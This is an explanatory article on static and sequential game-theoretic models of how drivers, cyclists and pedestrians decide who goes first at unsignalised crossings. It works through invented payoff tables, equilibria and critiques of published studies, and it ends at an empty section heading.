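# Static and sequential game models of drivers and pedestrians at intersections, and the move to noisy-choice models

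## How a crossing encounter becomes a game

An unsignalised crossing is a crossing or intersection without traffic lights, where road users settle who goes first. Examples include a zebra crossing without signals, a stretch of kerb where someone steps off to cross the road, and a junction where one driver turns across another's path. At each, a person's best move depends on what somebody else is about to do, so traffic researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several people's choices. In some of their models both road users choose at once, and in others they choose in turn. Most of these models assume that people choose without error. Newer noisy-choice models assume that people pick better actions more often, but not always.

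The main practical reason to model these encounters is safety. *Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, 2026) cites official figures showing that 405 pedestrians died in road collisions in the United Kingdom in 2023, 30% of them at junctions. Developers of automated vehicles also want such models because their vehicles have to anticipate what the people in front of them will do.

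### One pedestrian, one driver

A pedestrian stands at the kerb of a street with no traffic lights as a single car approaches. The pedestrian wants to reach the other side soon and unhurt, and the driver wants to keep moving without hitting anyone. In a simple model, the pedestrian can cross now or wait, and the driver can yield or go.

The pedestrian can see how far away the car is, roughly how fast it is travelling and whether it is slowing down. Distance and speed determine the time to arrival, which is how long the car would take to reach the crossing at its current speed. People do not seem to judge this time directly. Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, review evidence that pedestrians rely more on distance, with more of them crossing in front of a faster, more distant car when the time to arrival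 is the same.

The driver sees where the pedestrian stands, which way their head points and perhaps that they have a foot on the road. Neither can see what the other intends, and they rarely tell each other. In a field study by Nathanael and colleagues, summarised in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020), drivers could confidently infer a pedestrian's intent from a turn of the head alone in 52% of encounters. The two made eye contact in 13% of encounters and used explicit signals such as gestures in 2%.

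Right of way partly settles who goes first. The Highway Code's *Introduction* says that drivers in Great Britain must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and that breaking a "must" rule is a criminal offence. Drivers only "should" give way to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Ignoring a "should" rule is not in itself grounds for prosecution, but it can be used as evidence of liability in court. Similarly, the Hong Kong Transport Department's *Using zebra crossings* tells pedestrians that traffic does not have to stop until they have stepped onto the crossing, and advises them to take a small step onto it, if necessary, to show that they want to cross. Under both sets of rules, a pedestrian gains the stronger claim by stepping onto the crossing, which is dangerous if the driver does not intend to stop.

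Rules also work only as far as people follow them. British drivers turning into a side road should give way to anyone crossing it or waiting to cross. In a 2025 study of London junctions by O'Toole and colleagues, cited by Poulter and colleagues, 31% of drivers did so. Even a pedestrian who knows the rule therefore has to guess whether a driver will give way.

### The one-person model of gap acceptance

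The older approach, still a common one, models the pedestrian alone. Early versions looked for a critical gap, the interval between vehicles that a pedestrian is as likely to accept as to refuse. Later versions predict a probability of crossing, usually with the logit formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Here P is the chance that the pedestrian crosses and U is a score for how attractive crossing looks. When U is zero the chance is one half; it climbs towards certainty as U rises and sinks towards zero as U falls. In the version that Kalantari (2023), in *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, uses, the score is a weighted sum:

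U = b₀ + b₁ × (time to arrival) + b₂ × (waiting time)

The analyst estimates the weights from observed crossings, with a separate b₀ for zebra and unmarked crossings.

For *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks*, Khaki and Mohammadnazar (2021) filmed a three-lane crossing in Tehran for 90 minutes and extracted 1,359 decisions by 277 pedestrians, who accepted 760 gaps and refused 599. In their final model, which has nine predictors, each extra second of gap between vehicles adds 2.021 to U, and each second already spent waiting subtracts 0.089. For a pedestrian with a 50% chance of crossing, one more second of gap raises that chance to 88%, while ten more seconds of waiting lower it to 29%. (These percentages are calculated from the published coefficients, not taken from the paper.) On the quarter of the data they had held back, the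 model predicted about 92% of decisions correctly.

The sign on waiting time may seem surprising, since people often lose patience at a busy road, but the evidence is mixed. Crosato and colleagues contrast the usual assumption that people take riskier gaps the longer they wait with newer findings that those who tend to wait are cautious people who refuse such gaps. Both could be true. If cautious people wait longest, long waits will be associated with refusals in the data even if each person grows less patient.

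A more serious difficulty is that forecasting with the formula requires already knowing whether the driver will yield, which depends partly on the pedestrian. Khaki and Mohammadnazar enter driver yielding as a yes-or-no input alongside the size of the gap, and by the same arithmetic a yielding driver raises the 50% pedestrian's chance of crossing to 86%. Poulter and colleagues report a 2016 finding by Porter and colleagues that drivers were 1.83 times more likely to give way to someone who had already entered the crossing than to someone still on the pavement. So the weight on yielding may combine the driver's influence on the pedestrian with the pedestrian's influence on the driver. Kalantari argues more generally that gap acceptance models leave out how road users depend on one another.

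This matters more on some streets than on others. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) use the word "interaction" only when the possibility of meeting in the same space influences both road users' behaviour. If a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver neither slows nor looks, only the pedestrian has adapted, and a model of the pedestrian alone leaves out little. Such cases are common. Camara and colleagues report that a simple rule based on a ratio of distances handled most of the crossings in one data set, and that the rest would need something like game theory.

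### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Adding a second equation for the driver is not enough, because the driver's choice depends on what the driver expects the pedestrian to do. The pedestrian is also forming an expectation about the driver, which the driver may try to anticipate in turn. Camara and colleagues point out that this chain of beliefs about beliefs has no natural end, and that game theory avoids it by solving for a pair of choices that are consistent with each other.

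A game has players, here the pedestrian and the driver. Each player has a set of actions, such as crossing or waiting. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that player. A strategy is a player's complete plan for choosing actions. When both players choose once and at the same time, a strategy can be a single action.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Let u_P(p, d) be the pedestrian's payoff when the pedestrian plays p and the driver plays d, and let u_D(p, d) be the driver's. The pair (p\*, d\*) is an equilibrium if u_P(p\*, d\*) ≥ u_P(p, d\*) for every alternative p, and u_D(p\*, d\*) ≥ u_D(p\*, d) for every alternative d. An equilibrium need not be fair, or the best outcome for the two together.

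### A running example

The table below turns the encounter at the kerb into a game. In each cell the pedestrian's payoff comes first and the driver's second.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | (0, −4) | (−40, −20) |
| **Pedestrian waits** | (−6, −6) | (−4, 0) |

The numbers are invented for illustration. They are in seconds, and losses are negative, so a four-second delay is −4. An outcome worse than a delay is scored as the number of seconds a person would give up to avoid it. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) also uses time as a payoff. A pedestrian who crosses receives the time the car takes to arrive minus the time the crossing takes, about 2.67 seconds.

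If the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, the pedestrian loses nothing and the driver loses four seconds braking and pulling away again. If the pedestrian waits and the driver goes, the pedestrian is delayed instead.

If the pedestrian crosses and the driver goes, the outcome is a conflict. A conflict does not always end in a collision, because the pedestrian may jump back or the driver may brake hard. The payoffs, −40 for the pedestrian and −20 for the driver, combine the fright, the emergency stop and the chance of injury. The pedestrian loses more because they have no car to protect them.

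In the remaining case, the pedestrian waits and the driver yields. Both stand still, perhaps waving each other on, and each loses six seconds, more than either would lose by waiting while the other passed. In a 2019 payoff table by Wu and colleagues, which Kalantari reproduces, mutual waiting is no worse for a road user than waiting while the other passes. Kalantari's revised version adds a multiplier that can make mutual waiting worse, and the −6 follows that idea.

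A cell is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching alone. Cross/yield is an equilibrium because a pedestrian who switched to waiting would drop from 0 to −6, and a driver who switched to going would drop from −4 to −20. Wait/go is also an equilibrium, since crossing would take the pedestrian from −4 to −40 and yielding would take the driver from 0 to −6. Conflict is not an equilibrium because either player would do better by giving way, and wait/yield is not one because either would do better by going. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player settles on a single action.

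The invented numbers matter little to this result, because it depends only on the order of the payoffs. If the penalty for conflict were ten times as large, the result would be the same two cells. Wu and colleagues' table, built from different components, has the same pair. (Kalantari calls the two outcomes "dominant strategies", but neither action is dominant in the standard sense, because the better one always depends on what the other person does.) The sizes of the payoffs matter when players use mixed strategies, choosing among actions with fixed probabilities, or choose with noise.

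The game has two equilibria, so equilibrium alone does not predict who will go first. The pedestrian prefers cross/yield, and the driver prefers wait/go. Camara and colleagues note that theorists still debate what a player should do in such a case. Right of way can help by giving both people a reason to expect the same outcome. It can also change the payoffs, as in Kalantari's revised table, where a road user who pushes ahead without right of way takes a larger penalty for risk.

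### Who chooses when

The table lists outcomes and payoffs, but not the order in which the driver and pedestrian choose or what each knows when choosing. Models of crossings differ mostly in their assumptions about these two things.

In a static game each player chooses once without seeing the other's choice. A driver who decides half a second after the pedestrian, but before noticing the pedestrian's move, is still playing a static game. *Vehicles, Pedestrians, and E-bikes* (2024) models crossroads where vehicles may turn right on a red light as a static game. The turning road user chooses whether to yield, and the one going straight chooses whether to cross or stay. The game begins once the turning road user has entered the right-turn lane area and the other has reached the kerb or the crosswalk, and it ends when both have left the area where their paths meet. The same kind of game can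 describe two drivers. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), a study of displays on the outside of vehicles, a left-turning driver turns or yields while an oncoming driver carries on or yields. In that study, the choices represent each driver's initial intentions, which may differ from what the drivers go on to do.

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the follower sees the leader's action before choosing. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (2021) and *Investigating the Role of Pedestrian Groups in Shared Spaces through Simulation Modeling* (2022) both use this form for streets that pedestrians and cars share. The follower's strategy specifies a response to each action the leader might take. If the pedestrian leads, for instance, one strategy for the driver is "yield if the pedestrian crosses, go if the pedestrian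 waits". With two possible responses to each of the pedestrian's two actions, the driver has four strategies. Modellers solve such games by backward induction, working from the last choice to the first.

Other models repeat the choice as the two players approach each other. In the "sequential chicken" model by Fox and colleagues, which Camara and colleagues describe, each player repeatedly chooses between slowing down and continuing. Researchers also call leader-follower games sequential, but in those games one player has the advantage of seeing the other's move. In sequential chicken, both players choose at the same time at every step, and both can see what happened at the step before, so a pedestrian who notices the car slowing can act on that a moment later.

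## Static games with one simultaneous choice

In a static game, players cannot react to each other. On a real street, people usually watch each other for a few seconds before anyone commits, so this assumption needs some justification. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* justifies it for a cyclist meeting a car by treating the game as the extreme case in which both have one last chance to act.

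Read this way, the running example has the two pure equilibria already found, cross/yield and wait/go, and a third in mixed strategies. Some researchers prefer the mixed equilibrium because it gives a probability of crossing rather than only a yes or no.

### The mixed equilibrium of the running example

Suppose the driver yields with probability q. A pedestrian who crosses loses nothing if the driver yields and 40 seconds if the driver goes, so the expected payoff from crossing is −40(1 − q). A pedestrian who waits loses 6 seconds if the driver yields and 4 if the driver goes, so the expected payoff from waiting is −6q − 4(1 − q) = −4 − 2q.

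If one of these were higher than the other, the pedestrian would always choose the better action and would have no reason to mix. A mixed equilibrium therefore needs the two to be equal:

−40(1 − q) = −4 − 2q
42q = 36
q = 6/7

Now let the pedestrian cross with probability p. A driver who yields expects −4p − 6(1 − p), and a driver who goes expects −20p, since going costs nothing when the pedestrian waits. Setting these equal gives:

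−6 + 2p = −20p
22p = 6
p = 3/11

The pedestrian crosses about 27% of the time and the driver yields about 86% of the time. Because neither sees the other's choice, the chance of each outcome is the product of the two probabilities.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses, driver yields | 3/11 × 6/7 | 23.4% |
| Pedestrian waits, driver goes | 8/11 × 1/7 | 10.4% |
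| Conflict | 3/11 × 1/7 | 3.9% |
| Both hesitate | 8/11 × 6/7 | 62.3% |

These figures, like all the others for the running example, are calculated from its invented payoffs. They are not measurements.

People at a kerb do not choose at random, so the result is usually interpreted as describing a population in which 3 in 11 pedestrians cross in this situation and 6 in 7 drivers yield. Each person may have settled habits, but a stranger meeting them does not know what those habits are.

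In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian expects to lose about 5.7 seconds and the driver about 5.5. In either pure equilibrium, even the player who gives way loses only 4 seconds, so both would be better off if they could agree on who goes first.

### Why each probability depends on the other player's payoffs

As in mixed equilibria generally, the pedestrian's payoffs determine q, the driver's probability, and the driver's payoffs determine p, the pedestrian's probability. Oddly, this means that changing what one player stands to lose changes only the other player's behaviour.

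| Change to the payoffs | Pedestrian crosses | Driver yields | Conflict | Both hesitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 85.7% | 3.9% | 62.3% |
| Pedestrian's loss from conflict doubles to −80 | 27.3% | 92.7% | 2.0% | 67.4% |
| Driver's loss from conflict doubles to −40 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 2.0% | 73.5% |
| Both losses from conflict grow tenfold | 3.0% | 98.5% | 0.04% | 95.6% |

For the third row, suppose that a city introduces a fine for drivers who force their way past a pedestrian. In the new mixed equilibrium, drivers yield exactly as often as before, though one would expect them to yield more, and pedestrians cross about half as often. If pedestrians still crossed 27% of the time, a driver facing the fine would always yield, so drivers mix again only when pedestrians cross less often.

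Pedestrians seem unlikely to respond to a fine on drivers by staying at the kerb, and the equilibrium doesn't explain how people would get there. If drivers learned of the fine first, they would all yield, pedestrians would notice, and crossing would become the better choice for all of them. The street would then settle on cross/yield, which is probably what the city wanted. The mixed equilibrium is fragile in the same way without a fine. A pedestrian who puts the driver's chance of yielding slightly above 6/7 should always cross, and one who puts it slightly below should always wait.

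### Leader and Chicken

Game theory textbooks have long used road traffic as an example, but Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023) note in *“Game over” for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic* that traffic researchers seldom used the theory for many years. In 2014, Elvik reviewed the game-theoretic models proposed to explain how road users behave when they meet. Most of the models of two road users were games with a single choice. *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2024), a later review, criticizes Elvik's for leaving out differences between people, such as gender, age and experience.

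The two of these simple games that matter most for crossings are Leader and Chicken. In both, a player's best outcome is to go while the other yields, and the worst is for both to go. In Leader, a player would rather yield while the other goes than have both yield. In Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other, a player has the opposite preference.

Bjørnskau and colleagues think most road users have the preferences of a Leader game, because when both stop they have to negotiate again. The running example is a Leader game, since each player's payoff is −6 when both wait and −4 for yielding while the other goes. If the payoff when both wait were −3 instead, it would be a game of Chicken. The pure equilibria would be the same, but in the mixed equilibrium both players would wait in 78% of encounters instead of 62%.

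Both games are mixed-motive games, in which the players share an interest in avoiding a collision but disagree about who should wait. Bjørnskau used Leader to explain why people at some junctions yield in ways that contradict the formal rules. A difference between the roads, such as much heavier traffic on one, can lead everyone to expect that road's drivers to go first.

### Bjørnskau's zebra crossing game

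The best-known application of these games to a particular traffic rule concerns cyclists in Norway. Norwegian law lets people cycle on pavements, and there is normally a zebra crossing where a pavement or cycle path meets a road. Drivers must give way to pedestrians on the crossing, but cyclists must give way to drivers unless they get off and walk, in which case they count as pedestrians.

In a 2017 paper, the Norwegian transport researcher Torkel Bjørnskau modeled a game in which the cyclist can give way, cycle over the crossing, or dismount and walk over it, and the driver can drive on or yield. Under traffic law, either the cyclist gives way and the driver drives on, or the cyclist walks and the driver yields.

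Bjørnskau ranked the six possible outcomes for each player from 6 (best) to 1 (worst), without trying to measure payoffs. The table below shows the ranking as described in *Why did the Cyclist Cross the Road*, a University of Toronto Scarborough course blog post about the paper, with the cyclist's payoff first.

| | Driver drives on | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist gives way** | (4, 6) | (3, 3) |
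| **Cyclist cycles over** | (1, 2) | (6, 5) |
| **Cyclist walks over** | (2, 1) | (5, 4) |

Both players rank the two collisions last, in an order that depends on who would be in the wrong. The cyclist ranks being hit while walking above being hit while cycling, because a cyclist who was walking had the law on their side and can expect better compensation. The driver ranks them the other way round. A driver who has to yield would also rather yield to someone cycling than to someone walking, presumably because the cyclist is out of the way sooner.

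Walk/yield is not an equilibrium, because a cyclist who knows that the driver will stop does better by staying on the bicycle. This raises the cyclist's payoff from 5 to 6 and the driver's from 4 to 5. Cycle/yield is an equilibrium because the cyclist has the best possible outcome and driving on would cut the driver's payoff from 5 to 2. Give way/drive on is also an equilibrium, and it is lawful.

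The table alone therefore does not predict that cyclists will break the rule. To get that prediction, Bjørnskau assumed that the cyclist moves first and looked for a perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody relies on a threat that they would not carry out. Give way/drive on rests on such a threat. The cyclist gives way because the driver would drive on regardless, but a driver who finds a cyclist already on the crossing does better by braking. The cyclist can therefore expect a payoff of 6 from cycling, 5 from walking and 4 from giving way. In the only perfect equilibrium, the cyclist cycles across and the driver yields, which is neither of the outcomes the law prescribes.

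Bjørnskau then compared this with behaviour at three zebra crossings in Oslo. Cyclists reached two of them from a pavement and the third from a combined cycle and walking path. At all three, drivers yielded to cyclists in most encounters, as the game predicts. According to the University of Toronto Scarborough post, Bjørnskau had made the prediction as early as 2001. If so, the data confirmed a prediction made before they were collected, which is rarer in this field than fitting a model afterwards.

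The agreement has limits, since drivers yielded much less often at one of the three crossings than at the other two. Bjørnskau suggests that slow pedestrians crowd this crossing, so cyclists are already moving slowly and lose little by getting off. This is plausible, but the game cannot represent it, because it has the same six ranks at every crossing and its equilibrium has every driver yielding at all of them. Explaining the difference would require knowing how much better cycling is than walking at each crossing, which ranks do not measure.

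A simpler explanation for the drivers' behaviour is that they did not know the rule. TØI, the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics, showed about 600 road users sketches of a bicycle meeting a car and asked which should yield. A high proportion did not know that a cyclist should yield when crossing an ordinary road from a bicycle path. Drivers who believe that cyclists have priority will stop for them without any strategic reasoning. Counting who stops cannot distinguish this explanation from Bjørnskau's, because the outcome is the same under both. The two may also reinforce each other, if people form their idea of the rule by watching others.

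Even so, the game captures an interaction between driver and cyclist that a model of the cyclist alone would miss. The rule that cyclists should dismount depends on a driver who is willing to stop for a walker. Such a driver will generally stop for someone on a bicycle too, which removes the reason to dismount. When one side's compliance gives the other a reason to ignore a rule, the rule needs enforcement or strong habits to survive.

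### Payoffs from risk and time

Calculating a mixed equilibrium requires numerical payoffs, not just a ranking of outcomes. The 2019 model by Wu and colleagues, which Kalantari's thesis reproduces with small changes, calculates these payoffs from quantities an observer can measure on the street. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) chose this model in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* partly because few game-theoretic models in the literature state their payoffs explicitly.

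The model has two main ingredients. Risk, written k, is the vehicle's speed divided by its distance, which is the same as one divided by the time to arrival. A car two seconds away has a risk of 0.5, and a car five seconds away a risk of 0.2. The other ingredient is time: t_v is the vehicle's time to the crossing, and t_p is the time the pedestrian needs to cross. A weight, a, converts seconds into the same units as risk. A multiplier, c, accounts for the extra delay when both try to go and somebody has to brake hard or jump back. The payoffs, with the pedestrian's first, are these:

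| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | (k + a·t_p, k − a·t_v) | (−k − a·c·t_p, −k − a·c·t_v) |
| **Pedestrian waits** | (k − a·t_p, k − a·t_v) | (k − a·t_p, k + a·t_v) |

The risk term lowers both players' payoffs in a conflict and raises them in every other outcome. The time term raises the payoff of a player who goes first and lowers that of a player who waits. A stalemate gives a player the same payoff as letting the other pass, so the model is on the border between Leader and Chicken.

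The crossing probability comes from the same step as in the running example. If the pedestrian crosses with probability P, a driver who goes expects P(−k − a·c·t_v) + (1 − P)(k + a·t_v). Setting this equal to k − a·t_v and solving gives:

P = 2a·t_v / (2k + (1 + c)·a·t_v)

A closer car means a larger k and a smaller t_v, and both lower the chance of crossing. With a = 0.05 and c = 2, values invented for illustration, a pedestrian crosses 27% of the time when the car is three seconds away and 49% of the time when it is six seconds away. The formula thus correctly predicts less crossing in front of closer cars. Unlike the gap acceptance formula, it doesn't require the analyst to assume in advance whether the driver will yield.

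As the car gets more distant, however, P approaches 2/(1 + c), which is two thirds when c is 2. A third of pedestrians would then stay at the kerb even when the nearest car is a minute away. In the logit formula for gap acceptance, the chance of crossing approaches 1, as it should. The mixed equilibrium fails here because it treats every encounter as a contest, even when the car is too far away to conflict with the pedestrian.

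The pedestrian's crossing time does not appear in P, but it does appear in the driver's probability of yielding, which is 1 − 2a·t_p / (2k + (1 + c)·a·t_p). With the same illustrative values and a car three seconds away, a pedestrian who needs three seconds to cross and one who needs six both cross 27% of the time, although one would expect the slower one to be more careful. The driver yields to the faster pedestrian 73% of the time and to the slower one only 62% of the time.

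The weight a depends on how long the pedestrian has already waited at the roadside, compared with a tolerable wait that the literature usually puts at 40 to 60 seconds. In Kalantari's version, long waits make crossing less likely, on the assumption that people who wait long are cautious. Wu and colleagues had assumed the opposite, with a different definition of waiting time. In both versions, waiting time affects the pedestrian's crossing probability only because the same weight also appears in the driver's payoffs. It is not obvious why the pedestrian's wait should change how long the driver's own delay feels.

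Kalantari and colleagues repeat the thesis's mistake of calling the two pure equilibria "dominant strategies". The probabilities above belong to the third, mixed equilibrium and can't be used to find the two pure ones. In a simulator test at Leeds, Kalantari and colleagues found that a noisy-choice model outperformed the mixed equilibrium.

### Where the numbers come from

Wu and colleagues at least tie their payoffs to speed and distance, while other modellers choose numbers that seem reasonable. In the cyclist game in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cyclist's payoff is −500 for being hit while cycling, −400 for being hit while walking, and 20 for cycling across in front of a yielding car. In the mixed equilibrium with a human driver, the cyclist cycles across with probability 14/221 and the driver goes with probability 7/261.

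Multiplying these gives a collision in about one encounter in 590. A crossing where a thousand cyclists a day met a driver would then have between one and two collisions every day, which is unrealistically high. Both would stop in 91% of encounters. The paper acknowledges that the absolute values depend on the payoffs, and relies instead on the trend that collisions become rarer as automated vehicles replace human drivers. This is reasonable, as the trend held up when random noise was added to the payoffs, but the probabilities should not be read as forecasts.

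In another case from the same paper, the conclusion itself depends on a choice of payoffs that the paper makes without comment. The case removes cyclists' and pedestrians' priority over automated vehicles and imposes a fine of 15 for crossing in front of one. In the revised game the cyclist receives 18 for giving way to a car that goes and 15 for giving way to a car that stops, but never more than 5 for crossing. Here giving way really is a dominant strategy, since it is better for the cyclist whatever the car does. In the game's single equilibrium, the cyclist gives way and the car goes, which the paper takes as evidence that the fine would work.

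This result depends on higher payoffs for giving way as well as on the fine. In the original game, giving way to an automated vehicle was worth 5 to the cyclist if the vehicle went and 3 if it stopped. The revision raises both values to at least 15, on the grounds that giving way is now the correct behaviour. With the fine but the original values for giving way, a cyclist facing a stopping car gets 5 from cycling over and 3 from giving way, so cycle/stop is still an equilibrium alongside yield/go. The case for the fine therefore assumes that cyclists come to value obeying the new rule for its own sake.

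Another problem is that a single table gives every driver the same payoffs. In *Cyclists' interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*, Mohammadi and Kalantari found from recordings of real traffic that professional drivers were less likely to yield to cyclists than other drivers. Someone who drives for a living may lose more from a delay. A modeller can write a separate table for each kind of driver, but then has to decide what a cyclist knows about which kind is approaching.

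### Choosing between equilibria

More accurate payoff measurements would not show which of the two pure equilibria people reach. The mixed equilibrium avoids this choice, but under it they fail to coordinate most of the time. Right of way does not always determine the equilibrium either, since practice at the Norwegian crossings differed from the formal rule. In Bjørnskau's game, one equilibrium was selected by the order of moves, which a static game does not have.

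A static game begins with the players' choices, so it has no room for signals sent beforehand. Bjørnskau and colleagues point out that in both Leader and Chicken, a player who is certain that the other will yield should go, so credible information about the other's intentions is very useful. They cite the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed in 1971 that a driver can gain an advantage by not letting another road user catch their eye, because the other then cannot ask to be let in. A static game leaves out this kind of avoidance too.

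A related problem is that a real encounter does not end when both hesitate. The pedestrian is still at the kerb, the car has slowed, and both have to choose again. Suppose they replay the running example with the same probabilities until somebody moves. Of every 77 rounds, both hesitate in 48, the pedestrian crosses safely in 18, the driver goes in 8, and the two conflict in 3. The chance that an encounter eventually ends in conflict is therefore 3/29, or about 10%, compared with 3.9% for a single choice.

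Even that figure assumes that the players neither learn between rounds nor plan ahead. A pedestrian who expected a second chance would value waiting differently in the first round, so the equilibrium probabilities would no longer be 3/11 and 6/7. The payoffs would also change between rounds because the car would be closer.

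## Sequential games in which one road user moves first

Modelling the running example as a leader-follower game gives a single predicted outcome instead of the static game's two pure equilibria, but the modeller has to specify who leads.

### Solving the game from its last choice

A game tree is a diagram of the order in which the players choose. It starts where the leader chooses. Each of the leader's actions is a branch to a point where the follower chooses, and each of the follower's actions ends in a pair of payoffs. In the running example, each player has two actions, so the tree has four endings, one for each cell of the example's table.

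Backward induction starts with the road user who moves second, which is the driver when the pedestrian moves first. If the pedestrian has stepped out, the driver loses 4 seconds by yielding and 20 by going, and so yields. If the pedestrian has waited, the driver loses 6 seconds by yielding and nothing by going, and so goes. A pedestrian who can work this out expects to lose nothing by crossing and 4 seconds by waiting, and so crosses. The same steps apply when the driver moves first.

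| Leader | Leader's action | Follower's best reply | Payoffs (pedestrian, driver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | **Cross** | Yield | (0, −4) |
| Pedestrian | Wait | Go | (−4, 0) |
| Driver | **Go** | Wait | (−4, 0) |
| Driver | Yield | Cross | (0, −4) |

The leader chooses the action in bold. If the pedestrian moves first, the result is cross/yield, and if the driver moves first, it is go/wait. Either way, the leader loses nothing and the follower loses 4 seconds, so each player saves 4 seconds by moving first instead of second. Game theorists call this a first-mover advantage.

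### When a threat to go ahead works

A driver who moves second might try to avoid yielding by threatening to go whatever the pedestrian does. A pedestrian who believes the threat does better to wait, so the driver never has to carry it out. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Backward induction shows that the driver's threat not to brake is not credible, as in Bjørnskau's cyclist game. Once the pedestrian is on the road, the driver would lose 20 seconds by carrying out the threat and only 4 by braking, so a driver who cares only about the payoffs will brake.

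The driver's threat to go becomes credible when the car is too close to stop. The driver will then go even if the pedestrian steps out, so the pedestrian loses 40 seconds by stepping out and 4 by waiting. A driver can therefore get to go first by keeping up speed until it is too late to stop. The pedestrian's advantage from moving first also depends on the driver seeing the move. If the driver is looking at a phone, the pedestrian who steps out is back in a static game.

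### A pedestrian who leads

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* applies this reasoning to someone crossing a road where there is no zebra crossing. The model is what economists call an entry game, in which a firm decides whether to enter a market that a rival already occupies. The pedestrian moves first and either crosses or stays off the road, and the car then keeps going or brakes. The paper assumes this order without giving evidence that pedestrians usually act first.

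The pedestrian needs t_a seconds to cross a lane 3.75 metres wide at 1.4 metres per second. The car arrives after t_c seconds if it keeps its speed, and after the longer time t_c′ if it brakes. The pedestrian's payoff is the car's arrival time minus t_a for crossing, and t_a − t_c′ for staying out of the lane. The driver has a reason to brake only if the car would otherwise arrive before the pedestrian has cleared the lane. Backward induction gives three outcomes, depending on the car's distance.

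| Condition | Outcome | Automated car at 30 km/h | Human driver at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| t_a < t_c | Pedestrian crosses, car keeps going | Beyond 22 m | Beyond 37 m |
| t_c < t_a < t_c′ | Pedestrian crosses, car brakes | 13 to 22 m | 35 to 37 m |
| t_a > t_c′ | Pedestrian stays out | Under 13 m | Under 35 m |

The conditions come from the paper. The distances are calculated from its formulas, using its braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared and its reaction time of 1.5 seconds for a human driver.

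Moving first helps the pedestrian only in the middle row, where the car is at an intermediate distance. When the car is further away, the driver does not need to respond. When it is closer, the driver's threat to keep going is credible, because braking would not delay the car enough to avoid a collision. For the human driver at 50 km/h, the range of distances in which the pedestrian can make the car brake is only about two metres wide.

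The evidence for this model comes from simulations of a million random encounters for each type of driver. Pedestrians crossed more often in front of automated cars, which the paper attributes to the cars' lower speed and quicker reactions. Speed accounts for most of the effect. An automated car at 50 km/h would keep the pedestrian at the kerb until it was 28 metres away, so about two thirds of the difference between 13 and 35 metres is due to the assumption that human drivers go faster.

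The pedestrian in this game is also unrealistically exact. The payoffs contain no safety margin, so the pedestrian crosses even if the car would arrive a tenth of a second after they clear the lane. One further simulation lets drivers' reaction times vary. In about 3% of encounters the driver reacted more slowly than the pedestrian had assumed, and 0.036% of encounters, or one in 2,800, ended in an accident.

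### A vehicle that leads

In a shared space, pedestrians and vehicles use the same surface with few signs or markings, so they must work out who goes first. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* simulates such streets with three layers. The first plans a route around fixed obstacles. The second moves people and cars with a "social force" model, which treats a destination as a pull and other people as a push. When road users could resolve a conflict in several ways, the third layer models their choice as a leader-follower game.

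The car moves first because it is faster. It can continue or slow down, and the pedestrian can continue, slow down or deviate, which means walking behind the car. In the basic payoff table, the pedestrian does best by deviating if the car continues and by continuing if the car slows down. The car gets 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so with these payoffs alone it would always continue. Drivers in the simulation give way only because the model adds terms for circumstances such as how often the driver has already given way and whether another car is behind.

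The original model reproduced 117 conflicts filmed on a Hamburg street reasonably well, but its payoff terms had not been fitted to a substantial amount of data. In *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, Johora, Yang and colleagues (2021) fitted these terms to 103 scenarios from Hamburg, 30 from a university campus in Dalian, China, and 26 staged encounters in a car park at Ohio State University. They found that the simulation worked better with the car as leader than with the pedestrian or a randomly chosen leader, but they give no figures for the difference. If a scenario has several cars, the first to recognise the conflict leads.

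On average, simulated pedestrians were between 0.5 and 0.8 metres from where the real ones walked. The classical social force model, which has no game, was off by 1.1 to 1.5 metres. The newer model also handles cars and reactions differently, so its smaller error cannot be attributed to the game alone. The payoffs also don't transfer well from place to place. In Dalian, four of the ten game parameters came out as zero, including the weights on how many other interactions the driver is involved in and on whether the car is already stopping for someone else.

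Under the game's fitted payoffs, a sensible pedestrian never walks into a car that continues and never stops for one that has slowed. The pedestrian's other replies to a given driver action all give the driver the same payoff, so the driver compares a score for continuing with a score for slowing down, based on speeds, distance and angle. The solved game is close to a gap acceptance formula in which only the driver makes a decision.

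It also shows that the leader does not have to go first. Drivers in the Hamburg scenarios commonly stopped to let pedestrians cross, and the model can reproduce this by giving the leader a higher score for yielding. In the running example, the leader always goes first only because the payoffs make that the best outcome.

### Pairs of leaders and followers at a junction

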